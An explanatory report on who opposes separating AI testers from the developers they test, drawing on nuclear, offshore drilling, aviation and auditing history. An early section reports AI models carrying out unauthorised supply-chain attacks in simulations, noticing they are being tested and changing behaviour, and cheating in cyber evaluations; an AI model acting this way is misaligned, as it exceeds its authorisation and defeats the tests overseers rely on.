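# Who opposes separating AI testers from AI companies, and why

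## Who tests AI systems, and what separating the tester from the tested means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called developers or laboratories. Developers test their own models before release, and outsiders also test some of them, nearly always with the developer's agreement. In November 2026, California's governor, the Australian government and a committee of the British parliament each proposed making outside testing compulsory.

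A legal duty to undergo testing does not determine who may do the testing. The tester might depend on fees from the company being tested, own its shares, or have worked there until a few months earlier. Rules of conflict separation limit or forbid such ties. The people who support or oppose these rules are not always the same people who support or oppose testing.

### What a test involves

Researchers call a test of an AI system an evaluation. They usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. Others check for unrequested behaviour, such as lying or taking on tasks outside the assignment, and others examine the company's safety procedures. A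 developer that gets a worrying result may train the model to refuse certain requests, postpone the release, or fix the problem and test again.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, tested models on simulated multi-step cyber-attacks and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model able to finish one from start to end. In September it reported that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) in simulations. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed for tests of this kind so that evaluators can see the model's underlying ability, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

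Test results need a lot of interpretation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to get results that hold outside the test setting. Models increasingly notice that they are being tested and may change their behaviour. The AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, had agreed on five business days with Astra before its release but got four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. Because evaluations don't produce a number that anyone can check, testers have to judge what to test in the time they have and how alarming the results are, so their ties to the company matter.

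### Who does the testing

Apart from the developers, a few dozen private organisations worldwide test AI systems, according to an estimate that Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio are nonprofits. The consulting firm Accenture entered the field in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Most outside assessments go less deep. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most rely on public information and public products, and that developers who grant more access do so through individual contracts, with substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what the evaluator may publish.

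The US government tests AI systems through an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, which, according to NIST, followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as reported in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The office is small and currently has no permanent head. Its agreements with companies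 are voluntary, and it has no power to stop a release.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from November 2023. It describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests leading models before their public release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* makes the founding case for a government tester, arguing that companies' own safety research follows no common standard and that only governments hold the secret knowledge some national-security tests require. UK AISI cannot compel anyone to hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access was restored after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

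That episode shows the difference between voluntary and mandated testing. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer, or a government with influence over it, can shorten or cancel the test. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge at the White House in late September 2026 to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Mandated testing is required by law. California's plan, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state has already passed a law on independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that would work under a state licence. Australia's government wants companies to let in independent evaluators and a new regulator to make sure they do, according to Piper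 Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), but the plan still needs legislation. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access to models, and of independent verification, among ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

A testing mandate by itself requires only that a test take place. A legislature can order every developer to hire an examiner and still let the developer choose and pay that examiner, an arrangement known as developer-pays.

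### Five ties, and how rules cut them

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Brackwater has a new model nearly ready, and Ines Parr is the lead tester at an evaluator called Tolland.

Brackwater pays Tolland $2 million for the test, which is 40% of Tolland's income for the year. Tolland's directors know that a harsh report could lose them next year's contract. The mildest remedy would be for Tolland to disclose the fee, and its share of income, in the report. A stricter rule would cap the income an evaluator may draw from one client, or require all developers to pay into a common fund that pays Tolland. The strictest would bar anyone from testing the models of a developer whose money they take, so Tolland would have to rely on taxes or donations. Payment can also come in kind. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their computing power gives it a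 reason to stay on good terms with them.

**Who chooses.** Even if the common fund pays, Brackwater can still interview three evaluators and hire the most lenient. A disclosure rule would make it name the two it turned down. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A government could also restrict the choice to an approved list. Under the strictest rule, Brackwater would have no choice and would be assigned a tester, as a litigant is assigned a judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would assign auditors this way.

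A tester may own shares in the company she tests. Parr, for example, used to work at Brackwater and still has $300,000 of its stock. She can declare the shares. She can also recuse herself, which means stepping aside from the Brackwater test and perhaps from tests of its competitors, since a damning report on a rival might raise the value of her shares. Under a divestiture rule, she must sell. If Brackwater is a private company, she may find no buyer and have to give up either the money or the job. An exclusion rule would bar anyone with a financial stake from applying. Most such regimes also have a waiver, an official permission to take part despite the conflict, for cases where nobody else can do the work. The same measures apply to owners, since a venture fund with stakes in both Brackwater and Tolland has Parr's conflict on a larger scale.

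**Past and future employment.** Even if Parr sells her shares, she left Brackwater only eight months ago, has friends there, and may want to go back. Disclosure and recusal are again the mild remedies. The typical remedy is a cooling-off period, a required gap of perhaps two years between working for a company and examining it. Brundage and colleagues want the gap to apply in both directions, so that Parr could not write a lenient report and then go straight to a job at Brackwater. A lifetime exclusion is stricter still, and would shrink an already small pool of testers. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. The UK AI Security Institute says its own chief technology officer once led a team at OpenAI.

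**The same agency may both promote and police an industry.** Suppose the government now dismisses Tolland and gives the test to its Office of Industry, which also helps Brackwater win customers abroad. Nobody in the office has taken money from Brackwater, but a bad result would still count against the office's own export targets. The office could publish every finding so that outsiders can judge whether it is lenient, or split into two divisions under different chiefs. The strict remedy is a separate agency. CAISI is a current example of an agency with both roles. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates models for national-security risks, but it also serves as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. The Society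 for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that British MPs want a new regulator separate from UK AISI. Their main complaint is that the institute lacks legal powers, and they don't suggest that it promotes the industry.

### Testing and separation as two questions

A person can want Brackwater's model tested and want Parr to do it. The most obvious reason is her skill. If she is one of thirty people who know how to run the test, a two-year gap removes a thirtieth of the available skill. Another reason is access. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that organisations without a relationship to a laboratory often cannot get full access to its models, so under voluntary testing a fully separate evaluator may have nothing to evaluate. This argument is much weaker if testing is mandatory, because the law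 then provides the access. Evaluators and developers also have their own interests to protect. An evaluator that lives on developers' fees gains customers from compulsory testing but loses them all if the law forbids the fees. A developer may value an outsider's certificate and still prefer to choose the outsider.

The opposite combination also exists. Hatheway favours testing before and after release but objects to testers with ties to the industry, among which he counts CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists wants strict separation, with developers given no choice of auditor, but its fee scheme is voluntary. It assumes that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. This overlooks the tests by CAISI and UK AISI, although developers do decide whether those offices get a model at all.

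A group's opposition to a cooling-off clause isn't evidence that it opposes testing. The safeguards it would accept are better evidence of what it objects to. A group that would accept disclosure and recusal but opposes exclusion is objecting to the strictness and cost of the rules. A shortage of experts is a weaker explanation when a group opposes even the publication of fees.

### Four theories of who organises

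Political economists have long tried to predict which groups will oppose a rule. None of the four below wrote about AI testers, so applying their theories to testers is inference.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest does not by itself produce a lobby. Everyone in the group benefits from a victory, including those who did nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. A member will pay for the campaign alone only if *F* × *V* > *C*, where *V* is the value of victory to the whole group, *F* is the member's share of it and *C* is the cost of the campaign. Suppose a separation rule would cost five developers a total of $500 million a year and be worth the same total to 250 million adults. If a campaign sure to succeed costs $20 million, each developer would pay for it alone to save $100 million, but no adult would do so to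 gain two dollars. Olson allowed for exceptions, mainly large groups that already exist for another purpose and attract members with benefits that only members get.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries often want regulation, because the state can keep out competitors, hold up prices and hamper substitutes. An industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. Stigler's cases included limits on truck weights, which suited the railways, and occupational licences, which suit those who already have one. The outcome, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, was later called regulatory capture. Conflict separation is largely an attempt to prevent it. A large developer that reasons as Stigler expected would accept testing, because the cost weighs more heavily on small rivals, and would concentrate on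 influencing who the examiner is.

James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few or on many. He called it majoritarian politics when both fall on many, and interest-group politics, a contest between organised sides, when both fall on a few. Client politics, in which a few benefit at the expense of many, is quiet and usually succeeds. A policy that benefits many at the expense of a few needs an entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who can turn a scandal into votes. Compulsory testing has organised winners (the evaluators) as well as organised losers when developers pay for it. Banning developers' fees removes those winners, so the proposal needs an entrepreneur and is harder to pass.

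In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from them because they could sell on Sundays without legal competition. Yandle thought a rule lasts best when it has both kinds of supporter, one who gives a public reason for it and one who has money at stake. Applying these labels doesn't settle whether an argument is right, and the Baptists may well be right. Opponents of a rule can form the same pair, such as a researcher who sincerely fears the loss of expertise and a company that wants to keep a friendly examiner.

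| | Investors | Developers | Evaluators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson | Holders of large stakes lobby; small shareholders leave it to them | Few, with much to lose; organise early | Few enough to organise, mostly over fees and eligibility | Stays silent unless a donor or an existing group pays |
| Stigler | Back rules that protect companies they own; fight those that burden their start-ups | The largest accept testing and seek influence over the tester | Want compulsory testing and a licence that limits entry | Bears the cost of weak oversight and seldom notices |
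| Wilson | Resist separation as a concentrated cost | Resist it for the same reason | Split by source of income | Prevails after a scandal, with an entrepreneur to lead |
| Yandle | Finance a cause that others argue on principle | Join safety campaigners where a rule hurts rivals more | Can be Baptist and bootlegger at once | Responds to the moral case |

The theories differ about developers. Olson's gives them all a shared reason to oppose any costly rule, whereas Stigler and Yandle expect them to divide by size and bargain over clauses. A large developer that endorses a testing bill but asks for the bill's independence section to be deleted would fit Stigler's theory well and Olson's rather badly.

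All four can mislead, because they make it easy to infer what a group wants from what it owns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a public position in a November 2026 essay, where his principles for AI legislation included auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Paying a lobbyist or writing to ask a legislator to strike a clause is a lobbying act, which may or may not match the public position. An investor in Anthropic who would lose money from a strict rule has an interest, but the investor's view of the rule is only an inference until the investor speaks or spends money on the issue.

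## Nuclear power, offshore drilling and aircraft: regulators tied to their industries, 1946 to 2026

American officials have argued for seventy years about whether the people who check a dangerous technology may also promote it or be paid by the companies that sell it. Congress considered separating nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion in 1956 and did so in 1974. The Interior Department split its offshore drilling agency into three parts in 2010 and 2011 and recombined two of them in 2026. In aviation, Congress repeatedly expanded a system in which aircraft makers' employees do much of the government's checking. Defenders of these ties in nuclear power and aviation argued that experts are scarce and that a regulator that cuts its ties to the industry won't have enough of them, a claim that also comes up in disputes about AI testers.

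### The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe a government monopoly over nuclear materials and the plants that used them, which left no private reactor industry to regulate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the act made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, and the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing rules heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth. The AEC was a convenient choice for both jobs because, after years of monopoly, it held much of the country's knowledge of reactors.

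The conflict between them became a public issue in the summer of 1956. The AEC gave the Power Reactor Development Company a permit to build a reactor, although its own part-time panel of safety experts, the Safeguards Committee, had not recommended approval. Senator Clinton Anderson attacked the decision. He chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, and he ordered a study of whether every reactor application needed a public hearing, whether the AEC should publish its safety reports, and whether regulation should be fully separated from the agency's promotional side.

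Opposition to a separate regulator began inside the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In December 1956 its general counsel, William Mitchell, and Harold Price, whose division handled both licensing and industrial development, wrote a paper for the commissioners. They thought the biggest problem would be recruitment, because good scientists would join a regulator only if it belonged to a respected technical team where they could keep learning from researchers. They added that a separate agency would lose the licensing staff's day-to-day access to the AEC's physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers, and their direct contact with its laboratories.

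The paper thus treated a shortage of recruits and a shortage of advice as one problem, though they have different remedies. A regulator can attract good recruits with better pay or more interesting work, and it can buy advice from specialists elsewhere, as the AEC's licensing staff already did. Mazuzan and Walker report that in 1960 the staff used experts in fields such as meteorology and seismology, some from other parts of the AEC and some as paid consultants. The two branches that reviewed reactor designs then had a total of thirteen engineers and two physicists. The fear of losing some of them was reasonable, since three resignations would have removed a fifth of the reviewers. But a separate agency would also have needed only a small technical staff at first.

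Mitchell and Price also gave reasons unrelated to scarce staff. They wanted a single body to weigh safety against the benefits of the new energy source, and they thought a young industry depended on a smooth partnership with government. The commissioners agreed on 20 December that having two agencies would not, at that time, help build an atomic industry. Their chairman, Lewis Strauss, then wrote to Anderson to oppose the change. In the passages that Mazuzan and Walker quote, he doesn't mention recruitment. He argued for "singleness of administration", meaning that the same people should balance development and regulation, so more recruits would not have answered his objection.

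David Toll, the Joint Committee attorney who carried out Anderson's study, published it in the spring of 1957. He thought a sharper separation would make hazard assessments more objective and raise public confidence, but would also duplicate work and further burden scarce technical and administrative staff. He concluded that the arguments against a separate agency were perhaps more persuasive then than they would be once companies were producing atomic power commercially. The bill Anderson himself introduced that March required public hearings and published safety reports but did not split the AEC.

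### Separation inside the agency

The AEC tried to satisfy its critics with smaller changes. In December 1957 it replaced Price's division with one that did only licensing and safety work. The new division still reported to the general manager, who also ran reactor development.

The hearings that Congress required in 1957 led to a stricter separation. Once a case reached a hearing, the AEC barred the licensing staff from discussing its merits with the hearing examiner or the commissioners except on the public record. This protected the examiner from private influence, but it also cut him off from the people who understood reactors. In 1960 the Yankee Atomic Electric Company proposed minor design changes to its reactor, and the AEC's technical staff testified that they would not affect safety. The chief examiner, Samuel Jensch, was a lawyer and could not readily judge this himself, so he suspended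 the hearing for 45 days until the Safeguards Committee could review the changes.

Here a rule of separation did deprive a decision-maker of expertise, much as Mitchell and Price had feared, but the loss was repairable. The AEC first gave the examiner a technical assistant. At a congressional hearing in June 1961 James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, asked what would happen "if you gave him one more technical assistant and called it a Board". Congress authorised such boards in August 1962, and the AEC found fifteen people to serve on the first panel. Several came from the government's own nuclear laboratories, and another managed reactor projects for Phillips Petroleum. The AEC could find these experts partly because it accepted people with ties to the nuclear programme and, in at least one case, to a company in the nuclear industry.

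Some AEC officials resisted even an internal reorganisation. In 1961 Commissioner Loren Olson proposed that a director of regulation report directly to the commissioners, because he thought it unwise for managers with promotional duties to supervise regulators. General Manager A. R. Luedecke, who would have lost control of the regulatory staff, objected. The reasons he gave were red tape, duplicate support services and extra coordination work for the commissioners. The commissioners overruled him and made Price the director. According to Mazuzan and Walker, they acted partly because Congress might otherwise impose something they liked less, perhaps two agencies. They left this motive out of their published report.

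Two former AEC attorneys, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, spent a year on a University of Michigan Law School study of the licensing process. They concluded in March 1961 that regulation had to be fully separated from development. President Kennedy disagreed when a reporter asked him about the proposal, saying there was a "fair balance today" between the two. The Joint Committee's staff called it too extreme for such an early stage. The committee then asked industrial leaders and administrative law professors for their views, and the 33 replies showed little support for a separate agency.

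Most of those who replied preferred the AEC's internal reorganisation and a licensing board within the agency. Those on record as supporting the board included executives of Commonwealth Edison, Westinghouse and Consumers Power, along with the Atomic Industrial Forum and the Safeguards Committee. A company that endorsed the board may have opposed a separate agency, or may just have thought the board sufficient. Mazuzan and Walker don't give each company's view.

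The Joint Committee had its own interest in how the AEC was led. In 1962 the White House wanted to replace the AEC's five commissioners with one administrator, and the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, declined to hold hearings on the plan that session. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who advised the AEC, explained that the committee could control a divided commission more easily than a single head. Berman and Hydeman had also proposed a single head for the agency that would promote nuclear power. The committee's interest in keeping control may have made it less willing to break up the AEC, but this is an inference.

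Many of the opponents, then, were arguing that separation was premature. Toll had tied the argument to when atomic power became commercial, and in November 1962 the AEC itself told the president that the industry was close to competing with other sources of electricity. By Toll's reasoning, the case for keeping regulation inside the AEC was weakening, but Congress left it there for another twelve years.

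### The split of 1974

In 1963 the AEC moved its regulatory staff to a different town in Maryland, partly because its headquarters had run out of office space. By the late 1960s critics were attacking the agency for regulating the industry it had helped to create. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration, and both opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

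Besides improving safety, the Act's sponsors wanted to combine the government's scattered energy research programmes in one new agency, with the AEC's research organisation as its core. Supporters of nuclear power could therefore vote for the same bill as people who distrusted the AEC. Reactor companies also had reasons to accept it. A regulator that didn't promote nuclear power might win more public trust for their plants, and one with no other duties might issue licences faster. Both motives are inferred from what the industry stood to gain. The evidence is too thin to say which reasons its leaders gave for accepting the split, or how many accepted it willingly.

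The AEC's large technical staff and its national laboratories went to the research agency. The regulators no longer shared an employer with the scientists, which was the outcome Mitchell and Price had warned against in 1956. The NRC nevertheless opened 100 days after the Act became law and went on licensing reactors. Wellock and Boyle also recount that it survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

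The strongest version of the prediction, that a separate regulator could not find the staff it needed to function, was wrong, at least for the 1970s. It may have been right for 1956, when there were far fewer nuclear engineers. A weaker version, that the regulators' work would suffer without colleagues from the laboratories, is much harder to check. Checking it would require comparing the quality of safety reviews before and after 1975, since employee counts don't show whether the best engineers stayed or whether advice became slower to obtain.

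### Offshore drilling: divided in 2011, reunited in 2026

The Minerals Management Service, an agency of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the money they owed the government and enforced safety rules on their rigs. It had a financial as well as a political reason to favour drilling, since more leases brought in more revenue. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. Hogue (2010) notes in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* that the agency had management troubles before the disaster.

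Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split up on 19 May, less than a month after the explosion. His order created a Bureau of Ocean Energy Management to oversee energy development and a Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, and it moved revenue collection out of the agency (Snow, *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring*, 2010). The revenue office left on 1 October 2010. The two bureaus formally began work a year later (Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Completes Reorganization of the Former MMS*, 2011). Both stayed inside the department, so the separation was weaker than the nuclear one. It also didn't by itself restrict inspectors' work for oil companies before or after their time at the bureau.

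Salazar moved much faster than the AEC, where the same question stayed open for eighteen years. He could act by order, and he had a disaster on television every night. The evidence is too thin to name a coalition that fought him, but officials did see a practical risk. BOEM, the bureau that took over leasing, described a "crucial need for information-sharing" between the parts of the old agency, so that the split would not interfere with leasing, plan approvals or permits. The AEC had a similar worry about access to colleagues, but treated it as a reason not to separate, while Interior treated it as a problem to manage during the separation.

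The division between leasing and safety enforcement lasted less than fifteen years. The first Trump administration considered a merger, and on 3 April 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced one, promising to keep existing safety standards. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order in July. The new Marine Minerals Administration combines both functions. In the Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, officials argue that the merger will improve coordination and consistency and reduce duplication, and they cite more than a decade of experience with the divided system. In 1961, Luedecke made much the same case against an independent director of regulation.

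Opponents of the merger are easier to identify than opponents of the original split. E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026) reports that Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Jared Huffman, the senior Democrats on the committees responsible, asked Congress's watchdog to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight. The environmental group NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* says an independent commission had recommended separate agencies after finding dangerous conflicts of interest. Salazar had ordered the split within weeks of the explosion, so the commission's findings could support his decision but did not prompt it. The Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026) describes a mixture of reservations,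 support and indifference among lawmakers that April.

Neither side has shown how the division affected expertise. Coordination costs may have been real, but the department's stated aims don't show how large they were. E&E News reports that the administration also wants to cut the combined staff of the two bureaus by 20 percent, so if inspections get worse after the merger, it will be difficult to tell which change was responsible. The proposed cut also weakens any claim that the merger is a way to preserve technical skill.

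### Aircraft makers' employees as the government's examiners

Nuclear and offshore regulators were government employees whose agencies had a second mission, but in aviation the examiner may work for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can legally delegate certification work to qualified private people, a practice the Department of Transportation traces to the 1920s.

The manufacturer of a new airliner first applies to the FAA for a type certificate, the government's approval of the design. The FAA and the company settle which safety standards apply and which tests or calculations will show that the aircraft meets them. The FAA then decides which findings of compliance it will make itself and which it will leave to the company. A manufacturer with an organization designation authorization (ODA) has a unit of its own employees to make the delegated findings. An engineer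 in the unit might examine a part's test results and sign, on the FAA's behalf, that the part complies. FAA staff supervise the unit and can review its work, and the FAA issues the certificate.

The engineer therefore exercises the government's authority while the manufacturer pays her salary and decides whether to promote her. News reports have called this self-certification. The Department of Transportation rejects the term because the FAA keeps the power to oversee the work and holds the company accountable for compliance. The system also has a technical advantage, since the people who built a new design usually know the most about it.

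Daniel K. Elwell, the FAA's deputy head, told a House committee in September 2019 that Congress had kept expanding delegation since creating the agency in 1958 (*Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*). Manufacturers' trade groups such as the Aerospace Industries Association and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association publicly argued for fuller use of ODA units, mainly because waiting for FAA staff slowed their projects. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 directed the agency to delegate more. The evidence, including these public positions, is too thin to show which company or association secured which clause of the law.

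In March 2019 the FAA set up the ODA office that the 2018 Act required. That month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. Several lawmakers then turned against the system that Congress had just strengthened. AIN (2019) reports that at least one promised legislation to overhaul it.

### Ten thousand more employees

Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, defended delegation before a Senate subcommittee on 27 March 2019. He testified that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the work that company employees did on its behalf. The Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019) and AIN both report these figures.

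The 10,000 aviation experts in Elwell's figures existed and were already doing the work, but the FAA lacked the money to employ them. Much of the $1.8 billion would have been a transfer rather than a new expense, since manufacturers would have saved at least part of what they were spending on the same work. It is harder to know whether the engineers would have agreed to move, which Elwell's figures don't address. Some might have refused a government salary or not wanted to leave a company that builds aircraft. Mitchell and Price made the same point about nuclear scientists.

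His estimate also covers only the most drastic alternative to delegation. With far fewer than 10,000 new hires, the FAA could itself have chosen the company employees who act for it, or taken back the few findings that matter most to safety.

The crash inquiries gave some support to both sides. Each accident involved MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing employees with delegated authority had known of problems without telling the FAA. The investigators also criticised conflicts of interest in the system and weak oversight by the agency. An international panel of aviation authorities found that FAA staff had not fully understood MCAS, and saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some members of its ODA unit. It also questioned whether the FAA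 office that supervised Boeing had enough experienced engineers. But a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary considered delegation sound in principle and recommended improving it.

The international panel's concern about staffing complicates the argument from expertise. Delegation, which Elwell had presented as the answer to a shortage of government staff, may also help to prolong that shortage. An agency that leaves most of the detailed work to a manufacturer gives its own engineers less practice, and may end up without enough people who can tell when the manufacturer is wrong. The inquiries don't show how much of the FAA's weakness came from delegation and how much from tight budgets or poor management.

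Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which kept delegation but put new limits on it. The FAA gained the power to approve the individual employees who serve in the ODA units of airliner makers, although the manufacturers still employ and pay them. The Act prohibited managers from interfering with these employees' work. It also restricted delegation where the FAA had not yet checked a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react in an emergency, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

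Elwell's prediction remains untested because the FAA never took back all the delegated work. The Act did authorise money for the agency to recruit more engineers and other specialists, which is a smaller test of whether government can compete with manufacturers for skilled people. There is too little evidence to say how many the agency attracted from industry or how long they stayed.

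## Accountants and credit-rating agencies: the fight over who pays the examiner, 2000 to 2014

American law has required public companies to hire outside auditors since the 1930s. These auditors are more independent than the Boeing employees who made findings on the 737 MAX, because they work for a separate firm, but the company they audit still pays that firm. Arthur Andersen (2000), then one of the five largest accounting firms, reminded the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Congress had knowingly accepted this conflict of interest when it chose private auditors over a corps of government auditors.

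The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, left that choice in place in 2000 and tried to limit a second source of income, the consulting fees that auditors earned from the companies they audited. Later proposals went further. One would have limited how long a company could keep its auditor, and another would have stopped companies from choosing who rated some of their debt.

### What auditors sold besides audits

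In 1999 the five largest accounting firms took in more than $15 billion in the United States from consulting and similar services. That was about half of their revenue, up from 13 percent in 1981, according to the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. Most of this work was for companies that the firm providing it didn't audit. Consulting for audit clients made up a tenth of revenue, and almost three-quarters of audit clients bought none. Opponents of a new auditor independence rule concluded that consulting fees from audit clients were too small to matter. The SEC answered that these fees were growing quickly, since the share of clients paying their auditor more for consulting than for the audit had more than tripled in two years, to 4.6 percent.

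Firm-wide averages can also hide the pressure on one partner. Suppose a client provides half of a local office's income but only one percent of the firm's. If the partner refuses the client's preferred accounting, the office may lose half its income. If she gives in and a scandal follows, every office shares the damage to the firm's reputation. The SEC cited research making this point in reply to the argument that a large firm would never risk its reputation for one client.

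Some services created a different problem, whatever the fee. An auditor who keeps a company's books or values its assets must later check her own work, and she is unlikely to question her own figures. John Coffee, a law professor, added that while the reward for leniency had grown, court decisions and statutes since 1994 had reduced the penalty by making it harder for investors to sue auditors.

### Two firms willing to negotiate, three opposed

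In May 2000, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt announced proposals listing ten services that an auditor could not sell to an audit client without losing its independence, though he maintained that existing rules already prohibited most of them. He recalled in a 2002 Frontline interview, *Arthur Levitt*, that Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had offered to work with him, while KPMG, Deloitte and Arthur Andersen had told him privately that they would fight in Congress and the courts. Levitt was a party to the dispute and spoke after Enron's collapse, but Accountancy Age's *SEC Analysis*, written in November 2000, names the same three firms as the loudest opponents.

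| Firm | Position on the proposal | Its consulting business in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ernst & Young | Offered compromise wording in September, after its chairman had reportedly criticised the proposal | Sold to Cap Gemini |
| PwC | Offered the same wording, having earlier joined the opposition | Planned to separate it; talks with a buyer collapsed in November |
| KPMG | Opposed | Sold a stake to Cisco and prepared to sell shares to the public |
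| Arthur Andersen | Opposed | Split from Andersen Consulting but kept a lucrative practice of its own |
| Deloitte | Opposed | Its chief executive argued against splitting an integrated firm |

Ernst & Young may have been willing to negotiate because it had already sold its consulting business and had less to lose from the rule. This explanation fits KPMG less well, since KPMG was also selling its consulting business but still opposed the rule. PwC also had reason to want good relations with the regulator, because an investigation had found that more than half of its American partners had broken the existing independence rules. The positions in the table are on the record, but these motives are inferences from what each firm owned or feared.

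The large pension funds TIAA-CREF, CalPERS and the New Hampshire Retirement System asked for the SEC's proposed restrictions or stricter ones, as did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that the conflict of interest was real and growing. In Olson's terms, the funds and the AFL-CIO were existing groups that could speak for millions of otherwise silent small investors.

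Both sides had surveys. In one poll, 80 percent of investors favoured restrictions on consulting. In another, commissioned by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main association, 91 percent found audited accounts credible. The results are compatible, since people can trust audited accounts and still want restrictions on consulting to protect that trust.

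### The argument from expertise

Arthur Andersen argued that the rule would lower the quality of audits by cutting firms off from talent, knowledge and technology. It said that an auditor who designs a client's computer systems understands them and can better detect errors in their output. One who also performs the client's internal audit, the company's checks on its own controls, learns where the risks lie. Arthur Andersen also argued that specialists in computing or valuation would join only firms that offered a wide range of work, so the rule would make the "war for talent" impossible to win. It preferred disclosure, which would let investors decide for themselves whether a company's purchases from its auditor were worrying.

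Mitchell and Price had raised the same two fears, about recruitment and losing daily contact, at the Atomic Energy Commission in 1956. In accounting, the recruitment argument was weaker because the SEC's proposal let firms sell any service to companies they didn't audit. SEC (2000), which reproduces a letter from Levitt to members of Congress, reports that the overwhelming majority of the firms' non-audit revenue came from such companies. A computer specialist at Arthur Andersen would still have had plenty of customers. The loss of knowledge about a particular client was harder to dismiss, because consulting for one company teaches an auditor little about another company's systems.

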